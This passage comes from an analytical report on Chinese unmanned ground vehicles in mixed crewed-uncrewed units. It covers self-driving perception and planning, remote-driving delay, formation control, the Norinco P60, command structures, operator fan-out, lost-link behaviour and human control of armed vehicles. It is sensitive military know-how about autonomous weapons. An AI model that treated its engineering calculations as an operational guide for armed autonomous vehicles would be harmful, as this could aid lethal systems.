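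The better system still required three interventions over the whole course, all justified, including one for a closed gate and one for a fallen branch. Eight of the shape-only system's interventions were false alarms. The better system took about 20 minutes longer, but both were slow. Each took 14 minutes to cover 381 metres of car park, which is slower than walking pace.

Bu and colleagues let the software learn from the vehicle's own driving. While a person drives, the software labels the ground under the wheels as passable and the obstacles that the lidar detects with confidence as impassable, so nobody has to mark images by hand. When the vehicle drives itself, the software keeps sampling the ground it has just crossed and rates similar ground as easy to cross. When a model trained on spring and summer data was used in autumn and winter, this updating cut the share of impassable ground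 marked as passable from 34.5 to 19.4 percent. It also made the software slightly more likely to mark passable ground as impassable.

A fifth is still a lot of bad ground to classify as passable. Bu and colleagues also concede that their method assumes the vehicle always drives on passable ground, which is risky if the vehicle has started to sink. Even so, in the field their vehicle drove itself for 5.5 kilometres off-road at an average of 27 kilometres an hour. They call the run continuous but give no count of interventions. They describe the terrain only as complex, so it is hard to tell how much of the run was open country and how much was a decent track.

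Once each square on the map has a penalty score, the software plans a path. A common method simulates many slightly different drives over the next few seconds, adds up the scores of the squares each one would cross, and keeps the drive with the lowest total. The result is a short line on the map with a speed for each part. On a road, a stored map and lane markings limit the options. In a meadow there may be no useful map, and a path that looks good for 30 metres can lead into a corner between the ditch and the hedge.

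Errors from the earlier steps carry over into the plan. Min and colleagues tested planning with a deliberately inaccurate route, to imitate poor satellite positioning. Their planner's paths were on average 0.9 metres from the human driver's, and 2.1 metres from it at the end, which is enough to put a wheel over the edge of a farm track.

Finally, the software turns the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. The same command produces different motion on clay, gravel and a side slope. *DRIVE Through the Unpredictability* (2025), a study of how unmanned vehicles slip, attributes this to the contact between vehicle and ground, which depends on steepness, roughness and hardness. According to the study, the vehicle's sensors can't measure that contact directly. The computer can only compare where the vehicle went with where it should have gone, and correct for the difference in its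 next commands.

### Why engineers automate driving first

A remote driver always works from an old picture, since the image takes time to arrive and the command takes time to go back. At 50 kilometres an hour a vehicle covers 13.9 metres every second. With a total delay of half a second, it travels about 7 metres before a command takes effect. Then it has to brake, and the braking distance is

v² / (2μg)

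where v is the speed in metres per second, μ is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the ground, and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. With μ at 0.5, a plausible value for firm dirt, the distance comes to about 20 metres. The vehicle therefore stops some 27 metres past the point where its camera recorded the obstacle. That leaves out the operator's own reaction time. An operator who needs one second to react adds another 14 metres.

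An on-board computer removes most of the delay. If it processes a new map ten times a second, a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves only 1.4 metres between maps. The vehicle still needs 20 metres to brake on firm dirt, and 33 metres on slippery ground with a friction coefficient of 0.3. A map that reaches 30 metres ahead is therefore too short for that speed on slippery ground, whether a person or the computer is driving. At 27 kilometres an hour, the average speed in Bu and colleagues' test, braking on firm dirt takes less than 6 metres, so the same map is more than long enough.

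Delay is one reason to put the computer in the vehicle, and unreliable signals are another. *AlphaTruck* (2026), a paper on a one-fifth-scale test truck, argues that satellite navigation and radio are often unreliable off-road, so all the driving software has to run on board. With its software on board, the truck drives itself over rough ground at 6 to 10 metres a second, or up to 36 kilometres an hour.

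Driving requires thousands of small corrections that a commander has little reason to make personally, so it is an attractive task to hand over to the self-driving system. Other tasks can wait longer for a person. For example, an operator can study a figure in a window for ten seconds while the vehicle stands still behind a wall. Who may fire is a separate and harder question.

### Four ways to drive

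The driving mode determines how much of this work the computer does, and one vehicle may have several modes. Crews could switch modes during a trip, for instance by letting the carrier follow a crewed vehicle along the track and then steering it by hand at the ditch.

| Mode | What the person supplies | What the computer does | Likely trouble off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Steering, throttle and brakes, from a camera picture | Passes on commands; may suggest a route or speed | Delay, poor sense of depth and slope, a broken link |
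| Waypoint driving | A series of points on a map | Finds its position, drives from point to point, avoids obstacles | Wrong position, a missing or outdated map |
| Following a leader | A leading vehicle, with a crew or under remote control | Tracks the leader and repeats its path at a set distance | Dust, bends, a leader too far ahead to detect |
| Free route choice | A destination | Chooses the whole route and changes it when blocked | Dead ends, misjudged ground |

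Most public evidence on Chinese armed unmanned ground vehicles points to remote driving, as in the August 2025 drill and the video of the unmanned Lynx. In *China's Norinco conducts VU-T10 UGV trials*, Mandal describes the VU-T10 as a tracked vehicle and a separate remote control station mounted on a command vehicle. The tracked vehicle probably weighs about 12 tonnes. Norinco showed it firing its cannon but did not disclose the results of the trials.

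Remote driving across country is also harder than it looks. In *PATH*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 people drive an unmanned vehicle over a hillside near Beijing that they could see only through its camera. Most of the team works at the Beijing Institute of Technology, and one member is at Norinco's China North Vehicle Research Institute. The hillside had slopes of up to 30 degrees and ditches 10 to 20 centimetres deep. Each person made 15 trips, after more than eight hours of practice on average, and could take either a gentle detour or a steep short cut. Nobody exceeded 1.2 metres a second, a walking pace. At that speed the vehicle travels only 60 centimetres during a half-second delay, so the test did not cover the danger that delay poses in fast remote driving.

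The team used the 225 trips to develop software that suggests a route and a speed to the remote driver, with a setting for how cautious the driver is. At the bold setting, it recommended 1.07 metres a second on average and passed within 18 centimetres of obstacles. At the cautious setting, it recommended 0.43 metres a second and stayed 62 centimetres away. The drivers' average workload score, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 34.7 without the suggestions to 22.2 with them. This drop is weak evidence of a benefit, because the drivers looked at the suggestions and rated the workload they expected, always in the same order. Meng and colleagues also decline to conclude that the software caused the drop.

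The study still indicates where Chinese engineers think the field stands. In October 2026 it described remote driving as the dominant way to control vehicles on complex ground. Norinco's own vehicle institute was helping to make remote driving easier, which suggests the company did not expect remote drivers to disappear soon.

Waypoint driving frees the operator from steering, but someone still has to know the ground. This is easy for the camp patrol vehicle from the previous section, because its route is short, runs through friendly territory, and never changes. In an attack, the person who places the waypoints may be working from a photograph that doesn't show a new trench. Sun and colleagues' positioning method suits waypoint driving well because it also relies on a planned route.

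A follower can use the leader's tracks as evidence that the ground will bear a vehicle. If the leader has a crew, its driver in effect judges the terrain for the whole column, and the unmanned vehicles need much less software. *Sharing the Load* (2025), a study of robots that carry cargo together, cites an earlier trial in which two or three jeep-like vehicles drove on gravel roads at about 30 kilometres an hour. They kept their intended distance to within 10 metres by combining shared satellite positions with camera and lidar tracking of the leader. In a mixed group, though, the leader's route may not be safe for every follower, because a tank can cross a trench that a small carrier would fall into.

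Choosing its own route is the self-driving system's most demanding task. Driving software can now do this over short stretches, as the 5.5-kilometre run suggests, but doing it over several kilometres also requires some understanding of what things are, for example that a gate may open or a stream may have a ford. Vision-language models are the obvious candidates for providing that understanding. When Min and colleagues tested three such systems on planning off-road paths from camera images, the failure rates were 83, 58 and 56 percent. Those systems date from 2025 or earlier, and such models have improved very quickly since, so the results are weak evidence of what a system from late 2026 could do.

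### Keeping a place among other vehicles

A vehicle in a mixed group also has to stay where the others expect it. If it drives too close, one mine or shell can hit two vehicles. If it falls too far behind, it can't support the one in front. A simple rule for holding a formation is

u_i = k Σ a_ij [(x_j − x_i) − (d_j − d_i)]

Here u_i is the correction, in metres per second, that vehicle i adds to the common speed of the column; a negative value means slowing down. The sign Σ means that the terms for all the other vehicles, each labelled j, are added up. The positions of vehicles i and j along the route, in metres, are x_i and x_j, and their assigned places in the formation, on the same scale, are d_i and d_j. The factor a_ij is 1 if vehicle i has the position of vehicle j, from its sensors or by radio, and 0 if it doesn't. The gain k sets how strongly a vehicle reacts to an error. Each vehicle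 compares the actual gap with the wanted gap and corrects the difference.

Take three vehicles that should be 40 metres apart, so their assigned places are 0, −40 and −80. They are actually at 0, −30 and −70. Each watches only the one directly ahead, and k is 0.2 per second. The first vehicle watches nobody and keeps its speed. The second has a gap of 30 metres where it should have 40:

u_2 = 0.2 × (30 − 40) = −2 metres per second

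It drops back at once. The third has a gap of exactly 40 metres:

u_3 = 0.2 × (40 − 40) = 0

The third vehicle is 10 metres ahead of its proper place, but it starts to slow only when the second has moved back and the gap between them has begun to shrink. If the vehicles follow the rule perfectly, that gap falls to about 36 metres after five seconds and then widens again. After 20 seconds the third vehicle is within a metre of its place. In a column of ten, the correction would have to pass down the line one vehicle at a time.

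The lag disappears if the third vehicle also knows the position of the first. The rule then gives it −2 metres per second from the start, so the second and third vehicles drop back together and the gap between them stays at 40 metres. But a vehicle 70 metres back may be unable to see the first vehicle past the one in between and a cloud of dust, and would then have to get its position by radio. *Sharing the Load* notes the same limit on visibility for followers at long distances.

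A larger k closes gaps faster, but if the information arrives late, the vehicle corrects an error that no longer exists and starts to surge back and forth. The following distance must also allow for sudden stops. If the leader hits a mine and stops abruptly, a vehicle 40 metres behind it, travelling at 50 kilometres an hour on firm dirt, needs 20 metres to brake. That leaves about 1.4 seconds to detect the stop and start braking.

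Chinese engineers have built much more elaborate controllers on the same idea, which mathematicians call consensus. Each member of a network adjusts to its neighbours until all agree. In *智能无人集群系统跨域协同技术研究现状与展望*, 江, 温 and colleagues (2024) review versions for drones and ground vehicles that move together, including some that keep working when a link or motor fails. They warn that interference, limited bandwidth and link faults make information exchange inefficient, which weakens control and can make the joint task fail.

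The rule also doesn't account for terrain, so the path planner has to be able to overrule it when it would send a vehicle into a ditch. And it treats all the vehicles as if they moved alike, although a robot wolf is far slower than a tank. A different review, *多机协同智能发展战略研究* (薛, 房 and colleagues, 2024), makes a similar criticism of consensus-type methods for robots that work together in factories. It reports that these methods suited limited numbers of identical machines and coped badly with accidents and breakdowns, and it describes systems for open, changing surroundings as still at an early stage. Mixed groups on a battlefield have different machines, open surroundings and plenty of breakdowns, so they are close to the worst case for the simple rule.

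*Sharing the Load* mentions a looser alternative in which followers don't know which vehicle leads. Each one matches the average motion of its neighbours. This needs less radio traffic and tolerates changes in the group, but the average is a poor guide when one neighbour has to go left around a ditch and the other right.

### Norinco's vehicle with DeepSeek on board

The boldest public claim about a Chinese self-driving military vehicle is that Norinco's P60 can carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. Baptista and Potkin (2025) reported in *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, a Reuters investigation, that Norinco unveiled the vehicle in February 2025 and that it used AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its large language models. Communist Party officials promoted it in press statements as an early example of how China was using DeepSeek in its arms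 race with the United States.

According to Asia Times, Norinco displayed the vehicle at the IDEX arms fair in Abu Dhabi under the name CS/VP16B, which makes it a member of the Lynx family. Landship, a Chinese company co-founded by engineers from Tsinghua University, supplied the software and said it had combined its civilian self-driving software with DeepSeek's language models.

Army Recognition's *China expands its Lynx family with the new CS/VP16B* describes a six-wheeled vehicle that weighs 2.4 tonnes in combat condition and carries up to a tonne of cargo or two wounded soldiers. It can drive by remote control, or autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. It has a range of 200 kilometres, but its radio reaches only two. At 50 kilometres an hour it would leave radio range in less than two and a half minutes, so without relays it can use most of its range only if the self-driving software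 works.

It is much less clear what DeepSeek adds to the driving. Landship's *DeepSeek 军用场景智能化应用白皮书* (2025), a white paper on military uses of DeepSeek, was in circulation by 11 February, six days before the fair opened. Its research plan lists a demonstration of off-road self-driving with DeepSeek, on a Huawei vehicle computer, to be completed later in 2025. The plan's targets are for the language model to reason five times a second and for a companion model to interpret images once a second. At 50 kilometres an hour, a vehicle covers 14 metres between two such images. Bu and colleagues' system processes ten maps a second while driving at little more than half that speed.

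DeepSeek was almost certainly not steering the vehicle in Abu Dhabi, and the speed of 50 kilometres an hour most likely comes from Landship's ordinary driving software. A language model could work alongside that software on slower tasks, such as turning a spoken order into a list of tasks. This would be useful in a mixed group, where soldiers have no time to type in waypoints. Landship said on 27 February that it had deployed DeepSeek in the vehicle, but the white paper also lists the handling of spoken orders among the demonstrations still to come, so DeepSeek's role there was probably modest.

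Public accounts of the P60 don't give the length of a test run, the kind of ground, the number of human interventions or the distance at which the vehicle detects a ditch. Without these details, its speed of 50 kilometres an hour is hard to assess. That speed is fairly ordinary for self-driving software on a gravel road but would be remarkable in a meadow of tall grass. Reuters asked Norinco, DeepSeek and the Chinese defence ministry about their military use of AI and received no answer. It could not establish whether all the products in the documents it reviewed had been built. Landship acknowledged in its white paper that DeepSeek's reliability in complex military conditions still carried risks, and gave the example of unmanned vehicles in bad weather and under electronic interference.

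## How orders reach the vehicles and how many one person can direct

Even a self-driving vehicle needs someone to tell it where to go and find out what happened there. Suppose a company commander in a crewed vehicle wants an unmanned scout to check a farmyard 1.5 kilometres away. The commander tells an operator in the same vehicle, who marks the farmyard on a digital map, adds a road to avoid and a time limit, and presses send. The operator's computer turns these marks into a short coded message, encrypts it and passes it to the radio. The scout's computer verifies that the message is genuine, sends an acknowledgement and gives the destination to its path planner. On the way, the scout transmits its position, battery level and any faults every few seconds, and at the farmyard it sends pictures. The operator picks out the useful ones, the commander decides what to do next, and a summary goes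 to the battalion.

An order to a vehicle may take a few hundred bytes, while even a modest video stream of two megabits per second sends back 250,000 bytes every second. Ten scouts sending video at once need 20 megabits per second, and hills, buildings and jamming keep interrupting their radio links. A force with many unmanned vehicles therefore has to decide who needs to see what, and how much of the data the vehicles can sort before sending it.

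In the farmyard example the operator sits next to the commander, but drone operators are often much further away. According to *有人/无人机如何协同作战*, an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, crewed aircraft and drones mostly coordinate through the drone's control station and one or more levels of headquarters above it. A pilot can't exchange information directly with a drone over the same battle, so intelligence arrives late. The easiest improvement is to let the pilot receive the drone's pictures directly while the station in the rear keeps full control. At the next stage the station still flies the drone, but the pilot, with permission, can direct its sensors and weapons. The article calls this a transitional form, which implies that the pilot would eventually control the whole drone. That would be difficult for someone who is also flying a fighter. NIDS, the Japanese defence institute, describes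 the two-seat J-20S stealth fighter as the aircraft that controls a new Chinese stealth drone, and its second crew member is free to do this while the pilot flies.

Ground units can already use a shorter route, as the ZRY222's operators did from their vehicle nearby.

### Four command structures

How the group organises its decisions matters far more with twenty scouts than with one. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger then at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, set out the usual classification in *Commanding the Swarm* (2015). He distinguished four structures, from the most centralised to the least.

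Under centralised control, every vehicle reports to one planner, either a person or a computer, which gives each vehicle its task. Because the planner has all the information, it can find a good division of the work quickly. But centralised control needs the most bandwidth, and if the enemy destroys the planner or cuts it off, the vehicles get no new tasks. Scharre adds that detailed central plans can be brittle in a fast-changing fight even when the radios work.

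Under hierarchical control, a commander with 25 unmanned vehicles could divide them into five squads and give orders only to the five squad leaders, each of which directs four followers. A leader may be an unmanned or a crewed vehicle. Losing a leader leaves four vehicles without orders until another takes over, which is much better than losing control of all 25.

In coordination by consensus, the vehicles exchange messages and divide the work among themselves by voting or by auction. For example, suppose two vehicles have to search two buildings, A and B, and each bids its travel time. Vehicle 1 needs 40 seconds to reach A and 60 to reach B. Vehicle 2 needs 50 seconds to reach A and 120 to reach B. If the auction starts with A, vehicle 1 wins it with the lower bid and vehicle 2 has to take B, so the job takes 120 seconds. A central planner with all four numbers would send vehicle 1 to B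 and vehicle 2 to A, and both would arrive within 60 seconds. The simple auction produces a slower plan here, but it needs only a few short messages and still works if headquarters is lost. Auctions that let vehicles swap tasks afterwards would find the faster plan but need more messages.

Emergent coordination needs no messages. Each vehicle reacts to what its neighbours do, as birds in a flock do, or to changes they have made in their surroundings, as termites do when they build. A vehicle that keeps its place by watching the one ahead is a very simple case. Jamming the radio has no effect on such a group, and there is no central controller for an enemy to hijack. But a commander may be unable to predict what the group will do. A more basic problem on land is that a vehicle behind a barn can't react to neighbours it can't see.

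Scharre expected armies to switch between command structures or combine them. A group could use central planning while it has bandwidth and switch to local decisions when the link fails. It could also use different structures at different levels, with machines controlling the spacing between vehicles while a person decides when to attack.

Chen and Stewart used this scheme in their 2025 study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute and judged that the PLA is probably still at centralised control. The Chinese papers they surveyed on manned-unmanned teaming discuss only centralised and hierarchical control. Their judgement fits the drills on land, where operators steer the robots.

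Other Chinese writing goes further and describes groups of unmanned weapons that organise themselves like flocks of birds or colonies of bees, and develop a collective intelligence that no single machine has. Takagi (2025) found such descriptions in some of the roughly 370 PLA Daily articles on military theory from 2023 that he read for *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* *Overview of the Development of Distributed Cross-Domain Collaborative Unmanned Operations Technology*, by Wei, He and colleagues, describes a shift from centralised platforms to distributed networks as already under way. Its first author belongs to a PLA unit. Chinese engineers also publish on vehicles that coordinate by consensus.

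These findings are compatible with Chen and Stewart's. Much of the work on self-organising groups concerns machines working with other machines. When a crewed vehicle joins, its commander must be able to predict what the machines around it will do, and decentralised structures are weakest in predictability. This may be why papers about mixed groups keep a clear chain of command, even though Chinese laboratories are working on alternatives.

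### Command by intervention

Chinese writers propose to reduce the commander's workload by reducing the number of orders needed. In command by intervention, the commander sets the task and its limits, lets the machines run, and gives further orders only to correct or authorise something. Someone driving a single vehicle remotely may send thousands of steering corrections during a trip, whereas a commander using this method might send three messages: the original task, a warning to keep away from a bridge, and an approval.

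This requires the commander to decide, before the vehicles move, which events should make a machine stop and ask for instructions, such as a blocked route or a person in the road. If the list is too long, the machines ask so often that the commander is almost back to remote control, but with too short a list the commander learns of a mistake only when it is over. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, finds that PLA Daily usually treats autonomy as something commanders grant within limits while keeping the right to step in.

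Operators can also do harm by stepping in, and Scharre warns that they need training to recognise when a correction will make matters worse. In the auction above, an officer who sees vehicle 2 driving past building A towards B might reasonably order it to turn into A. Unless the software then reopens the auction, both vehicles will go to A and nobody will search B.

One remedy is to divide the supervision among several people. Scharre suggests one person could monitor the condition of the vehicles, another could set their goals, and a third could approve high-risk actions such as the use of force. This keeps each job manageable but requires three people.

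### How many vehicles one person can handle

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time the fan-out. The idea comes from Brigham Young University in Utah, where Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as a measure of how much attention robots demand. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, then related it to how long a robot stays active and how long a person has to spend on it. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, gave the version that is easiest to apply:

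fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person can expect to spend restoring it to its best performance. Dividing NT by IT gives the number of other robots the person can attend to while the first one runs alone, and adding 1 includes the first robot in the total.

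If a vehicle can drive unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one operator can handle

60 / 15 + 1 = 5 vehicles.

On ground so difficult that the vehicle needs help after 15 seconds, the number falls to

15 / 15 + 1 = 2 vehicles.

Crandall and colleagues expected this effect, since clutter and many possible paths shorten how long a robot can manage alone. With pure remote driving, performance collapses almost as soon as the operator looks away, so the neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out close to one. Better driving software would therefore let a unit use more robots with the same number of people, but the gain would be largest on easy ground.

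The machines in a mixed group are not all alike, so Crandall and colleagues also give a test for mixed teams. Each robot must be able to run alone for at least as long as the operator needs to attend to all the others:

NT_i ≥ Σ IT_j, for every robot i, summing over all the other robots j

A carrier might run unattended for 120 seconds and then need 10 seconds of attention, a scout 40 and 20, and an armed vehicle 30 and 25. While the armed vehicle runs alone, the operator needs 10 + 20 = 30 seconds to attend to the carrier and the scout, which is exactly the time available. The other two vehicles also run alone long enough for the operator to attend to the rest. If the commander adds a second scout, the operator needs 50 seconds for the other vehicles, but the armed one can still run alone for only 30. The team is now too large, even though the carrier can wait 120 seconds, because the vehicle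 that needs help most often sets the limit for the group.

Real operators will usually manage fewer vehicles than these calculations give. Crandall and colleagues derived the formula as an upper bound for identical robots that perform independently. In an assault, vehicles depend on one another. If the scout stops at a ditch, the armed vehicle behind it may have to stop too, and both need attention at once. Averages also obscure occasional long interruptions. If one of five vehicles gets stuck and the operator spends two minutes freeing it by remote control, the other four all run past their 60 seconds.

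The number of vehicles one person can direct also depends on the operator's confidence in them. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the two most common fan-out models predicted too many robots per person. Those models use a single neglect time, whereas the paper separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator thinks it can. The larger the gap between the two, the fewer robots the operator manages in practice. By the simple formula, a nervous operator who checks every 20 seconds on vehicles that could run alone for 60 would handle two of them instead of five. An overconfident operator would return too late, after the vehicles had already stopped.

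### One soldier and 200 drones

Chinese claims are far higher than these numbers. *Lessons Learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the American Institute for the Study of War (ISW), notes that the PLA has discussed since at least 2020 how AI could let one command node coordinate dozens of drones. In January 2026, state television reported on a drone test by the National University of Defense Technology. According to a summary of the broadcast in *PLA Watch* (Morris, Gao and Cheng 2026), a single soldier could control a swarm of more than 200 drones, while algorithms assigned the tasks and switched drones between scouting, diversion and attack.

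If the soldier attended to the drones one at a time, for 15 seconds each, every drone would have to fly unattended for about 50 minutes while the soldier dealt with the other 199. Many small drones can't stay in the air that long. The soldier was almost certainly giving orders to the swarm as a whole, such as to search an area, while software handled the individual aircraft. For the purposes of fan-out, the swarm therefore counts as one very complicated machine.

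The figure is still a useful measure of the software, since launching 200 drones and giving them different jobs is hard. But it doesn't show that one soldier can judge what 200 drones have found. If 20 of them at once reported something that needed a decision, and each decision took 15 seconds, the last report would wait about five minutes. It is also unclear from the television account whether one computer assigned all the tasks or the drones divided them among themselves. The size of the swarm doesn't settle this, because control of 200 drones can be as centralised as control of a single remotely driven tank.

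Ordinary practice is much less impressive. In their 2024 review of aircraft teaming, 吕, 冉 and colleagues wrote that people at ground stations control most drones, and that some drones still need two or more operators each. On land, two people appeared to run a single unmanned Lynx in Norinco's video. Ground vehicles also benefit less from swarm software than drones do, because a drone that loses its place can climb or hover, while a ground vehicle may already have driven into a ditch.

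### When the vehicle loses contact

All of this depends on a working link between vehicle and operator, which an enemy can jam instead of destroying the vehicle. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, armies responded to small attack drones in the war in Ukraine by disrupting the control link between drone and operator. Terrain can also cut the link to a ground vehicle.

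The fan-out calculation also applies to outages, because an outage leaves a vehicle unattended, even though nobody intended it. A vehicle that can drive unattended for 60 seconds can get through a 40-second outage without trouble, but a remotely driven vehicle travelling at 27 kilometres an hour covers 7.5 metres with nobody steering in the first second.

A common way to restore the link is to put a radio relay on a drone. *China's UAS Revolution Advances From Prototype to Practical Application* (Wood and Kite, 2025), a US Army publication, lists data relay and communications support among the jobs of PLA drones. A drone helps mostly because its height gives it a clear line over obstacles. Suppose a ridge 30 metres high lies 1,000 metres from the command vehicle, and the robot is 200 metres beyond the ridge. A drone hovering over the command vehicle must be about 175 metres up for a straight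 line to the robot to clear the crest. A drone directly above the ridge only has to be a little higher than 30 metres, but it is closer to the enemy.

A relay is also one more machine to look after. If its battery lasts half an hour, the unit needs at least two drones taking turns. Every vehicle behind the ridge depends on the relay, so it is an obvious target. The relay also does little against a jammer close to the robot, which can drown out the drone's signal just as it drowned out the command vehicle's.

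The unit therefore has to decide in advance what a vehicle does when it hears nothing. Three basic choices are available:

- **Stop.** This is the safest choice near soldiers and on unfamiliar ground. But the vehicle may block a narrow lane, and a stationary robot is easy to hit or capture.
- **Return.** The vehicle drives back along its own tracks to the last place where it had contact. It has already crossed that ground, which helps, but it may meet the vehicles following it. Jamming may have disrupted its satellite navigation as well.
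- **Continue.** The vehicle finishes its task and reports later. This suits a carrier on a known track. It demands the most from the driving software, and the commander can't call the vehicle back if the plan changes.

A sensible order would combine these options, for instance by having the vehicle wait ten seconds, go back if it still has no signal, and stop if it meets an obstacle. The choice also helps a commander who has lost contact work out roughly where the vehicle should be. Whether an armed vehicle may fire while out of contact is a separate decision that belongs with the rules on the use of force.

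### The tank as an exchange point

Crewed vehicles can also pass information between units. Camarena (2026), in *New Tanks Mark PLA Army's Integration of System Warfare*, describes the ZTZ-99B, a new version of the PLA's heavy tank, as an information-sharing node. The newer Type 100 tank and its support vehicle would scout ahead and send their findings to the ZTZ-99B, which would analyse the data and distribute it to other armoured vehicles, infantry on foot and other units. The older ZTZ-99A lacks the communications and information systems to do this.

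In a mixed group, such a tank could shorten the path that data takes back from the unmanned vehicles. An unmanned scout would need to transmit only to the nearest node, and the company commander would get a marked position on a map instead of ten video streams. Camarena suggests that AI in the network could sort the data by importance before passing it on.

There is little public evidence of how far this has gone. Camarena draws on a state media profile of three tank instructors, one of whom said his company was about to receive the new equipment in batches in 2026. Camarena infers from their unit that the 112th Heavy Combined Arms Brigade will work out the tactics for the new tank. The brigade belongs to the 82nd Group Army, which also had the trouble with mine-clearing machines. Camarena's account does not show a ZTZ-99B giving orders to an unmanned vehicle, and the vehicles it describes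 as reporting to the tank have crews.

A node is also a likely target. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) explain in *China's AI Arsenal* that Chinese strategists expect to win by striking the critical nodes in an enemy's network. They must assume that an opponent will try the same. Camarena notes that the Type 100 vehicles could act as nodes too, in which case losing one tank would not cut off the whole group.

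### Orders that a machine can read

Better links do not help if the orders are unclear. One warning in the Chinese literature is that commanding many machines at once may "cause chaos". For example, two officers might send the same vehicle to different places, or an operator with eight vehicles might give the right order to the wrong one. A machine may carry out a strange order that a soldier would question.

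The proposed remedy is to write orders in a form that a machine can read and check. According to an article on manned-unmanned teaming in PLA Daily (2023), for example, an unmanned platform should receive its task as a starting state, a final state and constraints on what happens in between. It should use these to keep its place in the formation, avoid threats and carry out the crewed platform's instructions with relative independence. By the article's account, unmanned platforms are not yet very autonomous, but complete reliance on control by the people in the crewed platform is a problem in a complex, fast-moving fight.

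This table illustrates the difference using an order to take ammunition to a squad. Its details are invented, and its last row goes beyond the article's three elements.

| Part of the order | As a soldier might hear it | As a machine might need it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Left unsaid | Present position, load, remaining range |
| Final state | "Get this to second squad" | Stop within 10 metres of a given point |
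| Constraints | "Stay off the road and be quick" | Closed areas, top speed, latest arrival time |
| Lost contact | Left to judgement | Wait 10 seconds, then return to the last point with contact |

Software can check such an order before anyone sends it, rejecting a destination inside a closed area or warning that another officer has already given the vehicle a task. It can also send the same order to twenty vehicles without each one interpreting it differently. A language model, such as the one in Norinco's P60, could fill in the fields from a spoken order for the officer to confirm.

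The purpose of the order is harder to write down. If second squad has moved 300 metres by the time the ammunition arrives, a soldier delivering it will look for the squad, because he understands that the order was meant to supply them. A carrier that has only the fields in the table will stop within 10 metres of the hedge the squad has left and report success.

### Central command and trust in machines

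Western armies deal with this problem with human subordinates through mission command. The commander explains the purpose, and subordinates choose how to achieve it and change the plan when the situation changes. A machine that can interpret a commander's intent would do something similar. The PLA has trouble giving even its officers this freedom.

*The PLA and Mission Command*, a study of whether Party control leaves room for mission command, describes a strict, top-down structure that allows no flexible interpretation of orders. It argues that Xi Jinping encourages new technology and weapons more than creative thinking that might stray from the Party line. Officers and soldiers therefore come to depend on orders from the centre and on automated decision-making, which an enemy can attack through the network.

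The RAND researchers Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in a summary of their study *Mission Command with Chinese Characteristics?*, find more debate inside the PLA. Some of its researchers argue that new technology and the volume of data will overwhelm senior commanders, and that lower levels should decide more for themselves. This conflicts with the leadership's wish to keep political control through central command, so the RAND team expects the PLA to adopt such delegation unevenly and incompletely. Even with full adoption, Party control would still conflict with military efficiency, and a habit of micromanagement could leave frontline units free in name only. Military Times, reporting on the full study in October 2025, wrote that a PLA that delegated more would hold up better against attacks on its command centres.

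An officer who micromanages a mixed group, checking each robot three times as often as necessary, can direct far fewer robots than the software allows. The RAND team also describes "skip-echelon command", in which senior commanders bypass the levels between themselves and the troops. Unmanned vehicles could make this more tempting, since a network that carries a scout's video to a captain can also carry it to a general. The operator might then get orders from both.

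Distrust of officers may also explain the PLA's interest in machines. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul examined thousands of PLA procurement requests from the last three years and concluded that China's leaders do not trust the military chain of command. They suggest the PLA may be tempted to use AI as an alternative to its weak and inexperienced officers. On this reading, the leadership could be more willing to delegate to software than to a captain, because software has no political ambitions and headquarters can set its limits in advance.

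Lim finds almost no support for this in PLA Daily, the PLA's own newspaper. The number of articles stating that the human commander keeps final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, which explains most of the increase, but the newspaper's position did not change as enthusiasm for AI grew. Lim cautions that it shows what the institution is willing to endorse, and that leaders could act differently.

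The procurement evidence is also more about software that advises commanders than about vehicles that carry out their orders. It makes distrust of officers a plausible motive for buying AI, but it is weak evidence that generals would give robots more freedom than they give lieutenants. The robots in the public drills had very little freedom, which suggests the opposite.

Distrust may affect the reports more than the orders. Lim argues that recent purges give officers a reason to tell their superiors what they want to hear, and that decision software using such reports will reproduce the distortion. Systems that rely on sensors are much less exposed to this, because an unmanned scout has no motive to misreport its position. A general might well prefer its pictures to a captain's account, but in most of the arrangements described here, an officer still chooses which pictures to send up and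 writes the summary that goes with them.

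## Which decisions stay with people

Operating an armed unmanned vehicle involves at least four decisions: where to move, what to observe, what counts as a target and whether to fire. People can keep any of these and leave the rest to software. Calling such a vehicle "autonomous", or promising that people "control" it, therefore means little without specifying which decisions are meant.

Suppose a tracked vehicle with a machine gun has to cover a crossroads while infantry pass behind it. A man appears on a flat roof 300 metres away, carrying a tube on his shoulder that may be a missile launcher or a drainpipe. Chinese writers distinguish three roles for the people in charge, and each divides the four decisions differently.

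With a human in the loop (人在环中), a person controls the machine completely. The operator steers it to the crossroads, turns the camera to the roof, judges from the picture what the tube is and presses the trigger. Software may steady the gun or draw boxes around things that move. Even this can affect the outcome, because if the software draws a box around the man on the roof and misses another man in a doorway, the operator will probably look at the roof.

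With a human on the loop (人在环上), the machine works from preset instructions and a person steps in when necessary. For example, the commander marks a crossroads on a map and gives the vehicle a sector to watch. The vehicle drives there, scans the roofs, labels a tube as a probable launcher and sends a picture to the operator, who approves or refuses the shot.

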